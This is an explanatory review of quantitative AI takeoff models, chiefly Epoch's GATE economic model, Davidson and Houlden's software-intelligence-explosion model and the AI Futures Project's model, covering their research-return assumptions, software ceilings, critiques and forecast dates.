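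The 30% depreciation rate comes from the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. GATE also assumes that waste heat limits how much the world can compute. Usable computing power levels off at 2 × 10^38 calculations a year, which is what very efficient chips could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches Earth. The simulations start at about 10^28, so this limit hardly matters until computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude.

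### From computing power to digital workers

At the start of the simulation, AI can do 10% of tasks. This share stays constant until the effective compute used in training reaches about 10^30.5 calculations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude until it reaches 100% at 10^36.5. GATE's effective FLOP gap is therefore about six orders of magnitude, compared with Davidson's four. The two gaps don't measure quite the same thing, because Davidson's starts at 20% and counts only cognitive tasks, while GATE's also includes physical tasks, which GATE assumes AI can do without robots.

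GATE also lets an AI make up for less training by using more computation when it runs. Using 100 times as much computation to run an AI is worth ten times as much in training. By default, the computation used to run an AI can increase by up to a factor of 100,000, which is worth about 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. An AI trained with 10^34 calculations could therefore already do every task, but the hardest ones would take 100,000 times as much computation as they would after a full-sized training run. The planner has to choose between training a larger model and using more computation to run a smaller one.

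GATE measures the AI workforce in digital workers, each of which does as much of a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10^15 calculations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At 2025 chip prices, the hardware costs a tenth of a cent for the easiest task and $1 million for the hardest, before any adjustment cost. Better chips and algorithms lower both costs.

The model combines human and digital workers with the same formula that Davidson uses for tasks, but makes tasks slightly harder to substitute for one another (ρ = −0.65 instead of −0.5). World output is then proportional to

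(combined labour)^0.65 × capital^0.35

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, the supply of digital workers is unlimited, and people move to the tasks AI can't do. Combined labour is then 5.8 times as large as it would be without AI, but output is only about three times as large until the economy builds more machines and buildings. Technology outside AI never improves in GATE, so all the extra growth comes from more workers and capital.

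The economist who reviewed the model doubts that a single fixed ρ can describe how people and AI work together. An AI that starts out doing routine work for experienced employees might later supervise or replace them. The reviewer thinks a changing ρ could alter many of the model's qualitative predictions.

### Research bought with money

GATE does not model researchers. Money is the only input to the laws for S and H, and digital workers produce only ordinary output. AI can therefore speed up research only by increasing research budgets. It does so mainly by enlarging the economy that funds them, although the prospect of more automation can also lead the planner to spend a larger share of output on research.

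Epoch measures research input in money to avoid having to track human and AI researchers separately, and argues that money becomes a more suitable measure as AI takes over research. But θ is constant, so a dollar buys the same amount of research effort every year. If better algorithms made AI researchers a hundred times cheaper, the same budget would actually pay for a hundred times as many of them. GATE omits this effect, which drives the software loop in software-only models.

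The default exponents are λ = 0.14 and β = 0.32. With a constant research budget, the growth rate of S falls by 26% the first time S doubles, mostly because ideas become harder to find and partly because of the ceiling. Doubling the budget raises the growth rate by only 10%. To offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the budget would have to grow almost fivefold each time S doubles.

The low value of λ reflects a shortage of human researchers. Epoch starts from a λ of 0.4 for research labour, based on the chess program Stockfish, and multiplies it by 0.35 to get 0.14, because some of any extra money raises prices instead of buying more research. This correction makes sense when companies compete for a limited number of people, but less sense when they can run more copies of an AI. Epoch's documentation lists the returns to software research, r, as 1.25, which is the figure for labour,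 but the paper's exponents for money imply an r of only 0.14/0.32 = 0.44.

If AI did the research, then with λ = 0.4, β = 0.32 and no ceiling, each doubling of S would speed up its growth by about 6%. But the default ceiling slows growth by about 8% over the first doubling and by more over later ones, so software progress would still slow down slightly. With a ceiling of 10^8, the top of the paper's range, software progress would speed up at first. GATE's default settings therefore prevent a software explosion both by leaving out the loop in which AI improves software and by setting a ceiling that would slow progress even if that loop were restored.

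Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that, for this reason, some AI researchers consider the model far too conservative. S could still rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew by about 1,000% a year to pay for it. They conclude that a software explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in GATE. Greenblatt calls the assumptions about software returns, faster research and factory construction "fatal", because they amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than people. He also notes that the model sets aside no computing power for experiments, although he believed AI companies were using more of it for research than for training or running their final models. He tried the model's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median forecast.

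The missing loop helps explain why an economy-wide model can predict slower software progress than a software-only model. The economy-wide model includes more feedback loops, but it replaces the fastest one with an indirect loop through world output.

### What the default settings predict

Potlogea and Ho report that, with the default settings, the planner starts by investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, close to a quarter of world output. World output then grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth can exceed 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. It passes 30%, a common threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of tasks.

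These results surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another usually did not prevent the acceleration. Many economists expect AI to have a much smaller economic effect. Daron Acemoglu, for example, expects it to add less than 2% to US output over ten years.

According to the announcement of *GATE*, the world can consistently gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research, but the announcement doesn't give a year for full automation. During automation, growth is between 2 and 20 times its recent average, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. The automation levels all refer to what AI can do, so actual use could come later.

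Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about GATE, write that the figure shocked them. Epoch recommends treating the results as a description of how investment and automation affect each other, not as precise forecasts.

The model's documentation also says that predictions near and after full automation are likely to be poor. In GATE, the main reason to train a larger model is to automate more tasks, so the planner stops training once AI can do everything that people can. Real developers would presumably continue, since an AI that can do things no person can do would be valuable. GATE can therefore estimate how long it takes to reach full automation, but it provides almost no information about the step from there to superintelligence.

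### Three optional frictions

Epoch built three optional additions to GATE that make the simulated economy behave more cautiously. The first accounts for research spillovers, which occur when competitors copy a company's better algorithm. Because the company can't keep all the benefits, it may spend less on research than a planner would. GATE models this by making the planner underestimate the returns to research. Even when the planner underestimates them by a factor of ten, investment in 2025 barely changes, probably because most of the money goes into chips.

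The second addition makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In a scenario Potlogea and Ho tried, the planner initially assigns a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. If AI passes that level, the planner learns that full automation is possible and invests accordingly. Together with the research spillovers, this uncertainty reduces the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

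In the third, people can't change jobs. If AI takes over half of all tasks, the workers who did those tasks leave the workforce instead of helping with the other half. In the earlier example with unlimited digital workers, output then doubles instead of tripling.

With all three frictions included, the world economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. The frictions slow the economy down, but the model still assumes that AI can eventually do every task, even when the planner is uncertain whether it can.

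GATE also leaves out progress in every technology other than AI, which is a reason to expect faster growth than it predicts. Other omissions, including regulation, robots and shortages of training data, are reasons to expect slower growth. Potlogea and Ho conclude that neither believers in explosive growth nor sceptics have good grounds for confidence.

### Spending, revenue and computing power since 2025

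Actual investment in AI has been far below GATE's path. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the largest builders of AI data centres, spent $226 billion on capital investment in 2024. The figure for 2026 is about $755 billion, according to their filings and earnings releases. Even that amount, which includes some spending unrelated to AI, is only 0.7% of the world output that GATE starts with. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. GATE's planner initially invests about ten times that share, even when the model includes spillovers and uncertainty.

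Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little in AI. Besides spillovers and uncertainty, they cite fear of future regulation or taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work as possible reasons. They concede that investors may also see something important that the model leaves out. The economist who reviewed GATE isn't convinced that companies do too little AI research, because companies also ignore some of the dangers it poses to others.

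The planner also never has to borrow. It can devote a quarter of world output to AI by reducing consumption and building fewer ordinary machines. Companies, by contrast, have to finance their investment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they need to draw on savings or raise money from outside investors.

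AI's earnings do seem to be leading to further investment. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that AI firms' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with some outliers. The five companies' capital spending is growing by about 80% a year. If that rate continued, which is far from certain, their spending would reach $25 trillion in the early 2030s. GATE's planner spends this much immediately because the model assumes it already knows the investment will pay off, whereas real investors wait for evidence.

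Technical progress, by contrast, has been faster than GATE assumes. In the model, software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives figures showing that it triples each year and that the computation available for training grows 3.6-fold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites four- to fivefold annual growth in training computation for the most advanced models. Epoch also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, while in GATE the cost of a unit of effective compute initially falls only about 2.2-fold a year. These two rates of decline aren't fully comparable, since making an existing ability cheaper may be easier than creating a new one.

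The adjustment cost also looks too steep. The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it more than triples each year. If the world's stock of AI chips grew that fast, GATE's formula would make new chips more than 20 times as expensive as normal. Supply can sometimes expand quickly without such a markup. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It shipped about 65% more chips, and better chips accounted for the rest of the increase.

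GATE therefore overestimates how much money the world would spend on AI and underestimates how much progress each dollar would buy. These errors partly cancel out, so the model could still predict a plausible date for full automation.

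## A software-only model with computing power held fixed

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) focuses almost entirely on a loop that GATE leaves out, in which better software makes AI researchers more capable and lets them run on less computing power. The model starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and it holds computing power fixed from then on. Only software changes, including algorithms, training data and techniques for getting more out of a trained model. An earlier Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), argued that this loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden estimate how fast and how far software would improve.

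### The starting point

In Davidson and Houlden's model, 30 equally able AIs replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They call such AI ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". The definition is a middle ground between replacing each of a company's researchers with one slightly better AI and replacing each with a million much better ones. Real AI will have different strengths from people, so the definition only requires that it speed up research as much as those 30 fast copies would.

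Starting the clock at a 900-fold increase in labour is a compromise. If it started at a tenfold increase, the simulated takeoff could last for years, and computing power would be unlikely to stay fixed for that long. If it started at a 100,000-fold increase, much of the takeoff would already be over. A rough calculation gives a number close to 900. If a company with 1,000 researchers can spend 10^21 calculations a second on running AI, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15, and AI does as much research per calculation as a brain does, the company can run the equivalent of a million people, or about 1,000 for each researcher.

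Davidson and Houlden assume that people cause no further delays, such as pausing the work to understand a new system, check its safety or assess the legal risk.

### From the research law to a doubling time

The model uses the research law from the first section, with research effort R made up of labour L and experiment compute C:

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

The exponent α determines how much research depends on labour. This formula sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) at 1, so fixed compute slows research down but never puts a ceiling on it. AI does all the research, and better software gets more research labour out of the same chips, so L is proportional to S. With C constant, the research law becomes

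growth rate of S = constant × S^(αλ − β)

A quantity that grows twice as fast doubles in half the time. Replacing S with 2S therefore multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β − αλ). Davidson and Houlden write p for αλ and r for αλ/β, which gives their rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

As before, progress speeds up only if r is above 1. When labour alone drove progress, r was λ/β, but including fixed compute lowers it. Davidson and Houlden's median values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 give an r of 1.2 with fixed compute, compared with 2.4 for labour alone.

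In this model, software "doubles" when it improves by as much as being able to run twice as many copies of the company's AI would. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months on this measure. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months, and shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, which they consider more valuable than extra copies.

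If r stayed above 1, S would become infinite in finite time under this rule. To prevent this, Davidson and Houlden set a ceiling on software and subtract a constant amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. They admit that this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse much earlier because further progress needs huge experiments, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

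### The four inputs

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 |
| Returns to software research at the start (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress | 11 |
| Effect of more labour on the pace of research (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

Davidson and Houlden sample the distance to the ceiling from a uniform distribution over its range. They sample the other inputs from log-uniform distributions, in which intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely. For example, an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

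Davidson and Houlden base their range for r on data on image-recognition software, which they adjust several times, both up and down. This range implies a 58% chance that progress accelerates at first. In a research note from March 2025, Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%.

A p of 0.3 means that doubling research labour makes progress about 1.23 times as fast (2^0.3). The value of p reflects both the penalty for adding researchers in parallel and the drag from fixed compute. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for the size of the penalty. They sample p and r independently, so a higher p with the same r implies that ideas get harder to find more quickly. They justify this choice on the grounds that the data are informative about the ratio r but not about the exponents separately.

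### How large is the initial speed-up?

With Davidson and Houlden's median exponents, running 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiplies labour by 900 but makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. The extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. Faster thinking incurs no parallel penalty, so it contributes a larger factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Other estimates rely on the judgement of AI researchers. Five researchers asked to imagine this increase in labour expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software, assuming that software accounts for half of progress. When the same five researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

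AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the research supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, instead relies partly on interviews with researchers, who thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. This suggests that a much larger AI workforce could still be productive with little compute per worker for experiments. With some further assumptions, it implies a speed-up of 21 times. The forecast also estimates the speed-up by adding up specific gains from abundant AI labour, which gives 5 times for an AI that matches the best human programmers and is roughly comparable to ASARA, and 417 times for a more capable AI that matches the best researchers.

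Greenblatt and Eli Lifland suggest imagining the opposite change, in which an AI company has a thirtieth as many researchers, all thinking at a thirtieth of their normal speed. Anyone who expects this company to fall far behind has some reason to expect a large gain from ASARA.

Davidson and Houlden choose a median of 8, lower than most of these figures, because weaker AI will have made many of the easiest improvements before full automation. The evidence is thin because two of the estimates come from the same five people, and the calculation that gives 15 depends on the guess that α is 0.5.

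Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives a software speed-up of only 3.3 with his quick best guesses. It assumes that computing power keeps growing rather than staying fixed, and that r is below 1, so there is no software explosion. Growing computing power lets the AI workforce grow faster than the human one did, and the software loop multiplies the pace by up to 1/(1 − r), or 2 when r = 0.5. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. Automation can therefore speed up research considerably even if the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating.

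### How far could software improve?

Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by starting from the human brain. If the brain does 10^15 calculations a second, 30 years of learning takes about 10^24 calculations. They assume that training ASARA takes 10^28, a tenth of what Epoch AI expected the largest developer to manage by the end of the decade. Training would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match human learning. Since both numbers are uncertain, they put this part of the distance to the ceiling at two to six orders of magnitude.

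The brain probably doesn't learn as efficiently as possible. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research found that training a language model makes the best use of computation with about 20 pieces of data for every adjustable number in the model. A brain has about 10^14 connections, so by this rule it would need 2 × 10^15 pieces of data. At one piece a second, it gets only about 10^9 in 30 years. A smaller network trained on far more data might match the brain with four to five orders of magnitude less computation, though people don't live long enough to learn that way. Because the rule may not apply to brains, Davidson and Houlden estimate this gain at one to five orders of magnitude.

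Better data could make learning another 3 to 300 times as efficient, and fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm could add a further factor of 3 to 30. With several smaller items, the gains beyond the brain add up to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of this range to 10, partly to avoid counting the same gain twice. Adding the gap between ASARA and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress.

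GATE's default ceiling is only four orders of magnitude above the software of 2025. Gains as large as those Davidson and Houlden allow would also be unprecedented. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. But Lukas Finnveden pointed out, in the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, that this measures how little computation developers need to reproduce an old ability. The ceiling concerns how much ability they can get from a fixed amount of training, which may have more room to grow. Davidson agreed that this weakens the argument for a low ceiling.

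### Working through the doublings

With the median inputs, software at first improves eight times as fast as before, so the first doubling takes three months divided by eight, or 11.4 days. Since r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, the rule multiplies this by 2^(0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1)) = 2^(−0.05), or 0.966, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days. If r stayed at 1.2, each later doubling would also be 3.4% shorter than the one before, and S would reach infinity after about 11 months.

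The ceiling prevents this. Davidson and Houlden count four doublings a year, so a ceiling 11 years away is 44 doublings away. Each doubling lowers r by 1.2/44, or 0.027. After the first, r is 1.17 and the next multiplier is 0.970, so the third doubling takes 10.7 days. The reductions in doubling time keep shrinking until r falls below 1 after the eighth doubling, and then each doubling takes longer than the last.

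| Doubling | r when it begins | Length | Time since full automation when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.20 | 11.4 days | 11 days |
| 2nd | 1.17 | 11.0 days | 22 days |
| 3rd | 1.15 | 10.7 days | 33 days |
| 9th | 0.98 | 9.8 days | 3.1 months |
| 16th | 0.79 | 11.6 days | 5.5 months |
| 24th | 0.57 | 24 days | 10 months |
| 26th | 0.52 | 34 days | 12 months |

Most of the speed in this example comes from the initial jump, which makes software improve eight times as fast as before automation. The pace peaks at about 9.3 times the pre-automation rate. In Chan and colleagues' model, by contrast, software starts improving at today's pace, and all the extra speed comes from each doubling taking less time than the one before.

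To compare these doublings with past AI progress, Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from more computing power. A year of software progress at the old rate therefore equals half a year of total progress. With computing power fixed, three years' worth of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the old rate, or 24 doublings. In the table, these doublings take about ten months.

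The conversion of the ceiling from years to doublings doesn't fit these assumptions. Ten years of total progress would take 80 software doublings, but at four doublings a year, even the highest ceiling of 16 years allows only 64. Davidson and Houlden nonetheless report that many simulations reach ten years of progress. Converting at eight doublings a year would remove the conflict, since a year of total progress equals two years of software progress. In the worked example, there would then be 88 doublings to the ceiling, progress would accelerate until about the 15th, and the first year would contain 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of total progress.

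### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden run many simulations with inputs drawn from their ranges and report the results to one significant figure:

| Total AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Finnveden explains the results with simple calculations. If r stayed at 1, software would have to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of total progress in one year. The median speed-up is 8 and the median r is slightly above 1, so achieving that much progress is somewhat more likely than not. The ceiling hardly matters, because it is usually much further away.

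Ten years of progress requires many doublings, so both r and the ceiling matter more. When Finnveden removed the ceiling, about 60% of simulations made ten years of progress within one year. With the ceiling restored and r set to 3.6, the share was again about 60%, which is also the chance that the ceiling is more than ten years of progress away. If making ten years of progress in one year requires both a high enough r and a distant enough ceiling, the chance is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A run in which r stayed constant until software hit the ceiling gave 33%. In the actual model, r falls gradually, which lowers the chance to about 20%.

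For a sense of scale, Davidson and Houlden note that going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took about three years, and reaching OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took three more. Six years of progress corresponds to a millionfold increase in effective compute. Using an estimate by Greenblatt, they suggest that an increase of that size could turn 30,000 AIs that match top experts and think at 30 times human speed into 30 million much more capable ones that think at 120 times human speed.

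They conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. A thirtyfold speed-up would require either about 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains or a radically new way of building AI. They roughly estimate that AI 2027's median forecast amounts to six years of progress in eight months, and they put the chance of an even faster takeoff at about 20%. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* also considers very rapid progress after full automation quite plausible, because the known bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

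In these comparisons, the "recent" pace means the pace from 2020 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress has accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, driven by reasoning models. Three years of progress at the 2020 to 2024 rate would therefore be less of a speedup over the current pace than it sounds.

### Retraining and a gradual start

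To benefit from a better algorithm, a company usually has to train a new model. Davidson and Houlden include this delay in their estimate of the initial speed-up, but it would become a growing bottleneck if training still took as long when research was much faster. In a variant of the model, training time therefore has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Developers achieve this by using one extra doubling of software to shorten training instead of making AI more capable. If it previously took five doublings of software to double the pace, it now takes six. In the doubling-time rule, the exponent x = p(1/r − 1) becomes

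x/(1 + |x|)

This makes progress speed up more slowly, but also slow down more slowly, because developers can let training runs get longer again as research loses pace. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years from 17% to 19%. The variant covers only how training time changes after the start, so it doesn't test whether developers could keep up with an initial doubling time of 11 days when training a new model currently takes about three months.

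Another variant replaces the sudden jump with a gradual rise. AI initially adds 10% to the pace of software progress, and its contribution grows over five years to the full speed-up of between 2 and 32 times. Davidson and Houlden attribute this growth to computing power, which doubles 12 times over the five years and then stops growing. Because the simulation starts with less advanced software, they raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and move the ceiling three orders of magnitude further away.

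| Total AI progress within one year | Main model | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 32% |

One commenter was confused that the gradual version gave a higher chance of ten years of progress, since AI that gradually speeds up research should use up easy improvements before full automation and leave fewer for afterwards. Davidson replied that the main model already accounts for this with a lower r and a nearer ceiling. The gradual version removes those deductions, and removing them had a larger effect than simulating the gradual start. With the original inputs, the gradual version gives a slower takeoff, so the higher chance comes from the new inputs.

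### Guesswork, genius and missing data

Another commenter objected that the paper's mathematics makes its guesses look better supported than they are. Davidson and Houlden put the possible gain from a fundamentally better learning algorithm at 3 to 30 times, but the commenter saw no reason it couldn't be 300 times or three million. Known physical limits barely constrain the gain. Davidson conceded that this estimate was especially poorly grounded. He had asked people to guess the gains and had others review the results. He agreed that the range for the ceiling should be wider, which would put more weight on very dramatic outcomes.

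But he disagreed that the model is too complicated, since the whole simulation takes four lines of code and anyone can change the inputs and see the results. When he raised the ceiling on gains beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points. Having to guess the ceiling is therefore a serious problem for predicting how far a software explosion could go, but much less of a problem for the claim that AI could make three years of progress in one.

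The model may also make r fall too slowly. If r starts at 4, the model keeps it above 1 for three quarters of the way to the ceiling. Davidson thinks r could easily drop below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, even if the ceiling is 15 orders of magnitude away. The simulations would then overestimate the chance of ten years of progress in one year.

Another objection is that the model measures ability in numbers of copies, but some discoveries may need a genius whom no number of average researchers could replace. Davidson agrees that greater intelligence will probably drive most of the progress. His method estimates how many extra researchers would be worth as much as a small increase in ability, and assumes that each further increase of the same size helps by the same factor. This unrealistically treats extra copies as useful without limit. He hopes the error roughly cancels out, because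 most of the "copies" in the model represent smarter AI.

This method may overestimate how much smarter AI speeds up research. Davidson's median inputs imply that training AI with ten times the effective compute makes research four times as fast. His estimate of the same effect from surveys of AI researchers was only 2.2 times as fast. A smaller effect would mean a lower r, and the median r of 1.2 is not far above the point where progress stops accelerating.

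Training data may be a more basic problem. Much of the recent progress that the model attributes to software came from training on text that already existed on the internet, and AI researchers have no second internet to train on. Davidson considers the neglect of data one of the biggest weaknesses of this model and of most thinking about intelligence explosions. AI would have to produce its own data, for example by building practice environments or recording solutions to difficult tasks. He sees some reason for optimism, because internet text teaches many practical skills poorly and a large AI workforce could create material aimed at them.

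Several of these objections suggest that the model is too aggressive, but holding computing power fixed is a conservative assumption. One commenter expected AI companies' computing power to grow two- to fourfold a year during the takeoff. By Davidson's rough estimate, tripling computing power would make the later stages two to three times as fast. The tripling would add less to total progress, perhaps giving eleven years of progress in one year instead of ten, because software progress slows fairly quickly once r falls below 1.

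## Software-centred models that let computing power grow

A modeller can also simulate software research in detail and let computing power grow along a path chosen in advance. AI then gets more chips every year but can't design better ones, build factories or enlarge the economy that pays for them. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model works this way, as does a simpler one that METR, which tests AI models, published two months later.

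### Coding, research taste and superintelligence

The AI Futures Model follows the leading AI company through three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. To estimate when this will happen, the December version extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizon to the level AI Futures Project guesses an automated coder would need. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI can complete with a given success rate.

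It then corrects for three possibilities: growth in chips and staff may slow, AI may speed up the research that improves AI, and each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last. It includes the third because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, finds that removing the third correction delays his forecast date for an automated coder by five years, to 2034.

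The second stage is about research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. It ends with full automation of AI research, when AI's taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. The project defines a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

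The model separates coding from taste because they have different limits. Faster coding lets a company set up more experiments, but those still need chips. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of the forecasters, recalls that even infinite coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster in the model. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so a fivefold improvement yields five times as much research effort from the same chips. Lifland therefore expects a very fast takeoff to come mostly from taste.

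### When better taste is enough by itself

If the company gets no more chips and faster coding no longer helps, whether progress still speeds up depends on two numbers, m and β. When software efficiency rises by one order of magnitude, better research taste raises research effort by m orders of magnitude. β is the rate of diminishing returns. Progress speeds up if m is larger than β, and AI Futures Project calls this speed-up a taste-only singularity.

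It is the same condition as in the research law, with m in place of λ, so the returns to software research are r = m/β. The project reports its results as b, the length of each doubling of research speed divided by the length of the one before. The two measures are linked by

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

With Lifland's median settings, b is 1.2, which makes r about 0.8. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so there is no taste-only singularity. But the settings are very uncertain. Successive doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and b is below 0.7 (r above about 2) in 17%. Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, which is between 0.8 and 2.

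To estimate m, the forecasters used surveys in December to estimate that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher. They then assumed that AI would move through the human range in taste about as quickly as it has in other fields. The historical record of AI progress determines β. The weak point is the speed at which taste improves. According to AXRP, Lifland considers it the most important input for a fast takeoff and almost unstudied, at least in public.

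### How long takeoff takes

| From automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

The model's median takeoff time is therefore more than three years, while Lifland's is less. He expects a faster takeoff mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to appear than software improvements, so he raises the chance of a takeoff within one year only slightly. They matter more if the software loop is too weak to keep accelerating, because they could still bring superintelligence within three years. He also expects companies with plenty of AI labour to choose research that needs fewer experiments.

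Another forecaster at the project handles the omission more mechanically, by limiting the time from automated coder to AI that matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each simulation is equally likely to have a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no maximum. A quarter of the simulations also have a minimum of six months, to allow for unforeseen delays. These limits are guesses, but they reflect AI Futures Project's view that accounting for the missing loops would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

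Subtracting one median forecast date from another does not give the median takeoff duration. On AXRP, Lifland gives medians of about 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts (both dates predate the 2026 revisions), but his median for the interval between them is only about 1.25 years. The dates are further apart because both the wait for the first milestone and the interval after it have a long tail of slow cases, and combining the two tails pushes the second median date back by more than the median interval.

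### From AI 2027 to the current version

The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 was a software-only model. It started from a "superhuman coder", a higher bar than the automated coder. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a coding staff in which everyone is as good as the company's best coder, works 30 times as fast and has 30 copies. For each step from there to superintelligence, the forecasters estimated how long people would need without AI's help and divided by the speed-up from AI. In Lifland's example on AXRP, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months when AI makes research five times as fast.

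He considers the human-only times the weakest part of this method, because it is hard even to know how to ask researchers about them. With the median inputs, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The AI Futures Model predicts a slower takeoff mainly because it assumes taste improves more slowly, though it still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median.

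The companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive mistakenly ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for as long as that help continued. With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. AI assistance has a smaller effect in the new model, partly because this mistake was corrected, and that accounts for about two of the five years. Slower growth in chips and staff, treating experiment compute as a separate input, and updated parameters add about a year each.

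Revisions during 2026 have brought the dates forward again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The dates are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. AI Futures Project finds that Kokotajlo's date slips from June to October 2028 if the time horizon currently doubles every 4.5 months rather than every 4.

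The latest revision, with forecasts from August 2026, adds two ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. In the full model, each doubling takes less time as full automation approaches.

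Time horizons, revenue and uplift all give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and Lifland looked at the simple model's results before setting his inputs for uplift. Readers also questioned the use of revenue and uplift as measures. Revenue can rise because more companies adopt AI, even if AI gets no better, and programmers could become 20 times as productive while AI still couldn't work without them. The project replies that AI is taking over coding gradually, so uplift is a reasonable indicator of how much coding is left to automate.

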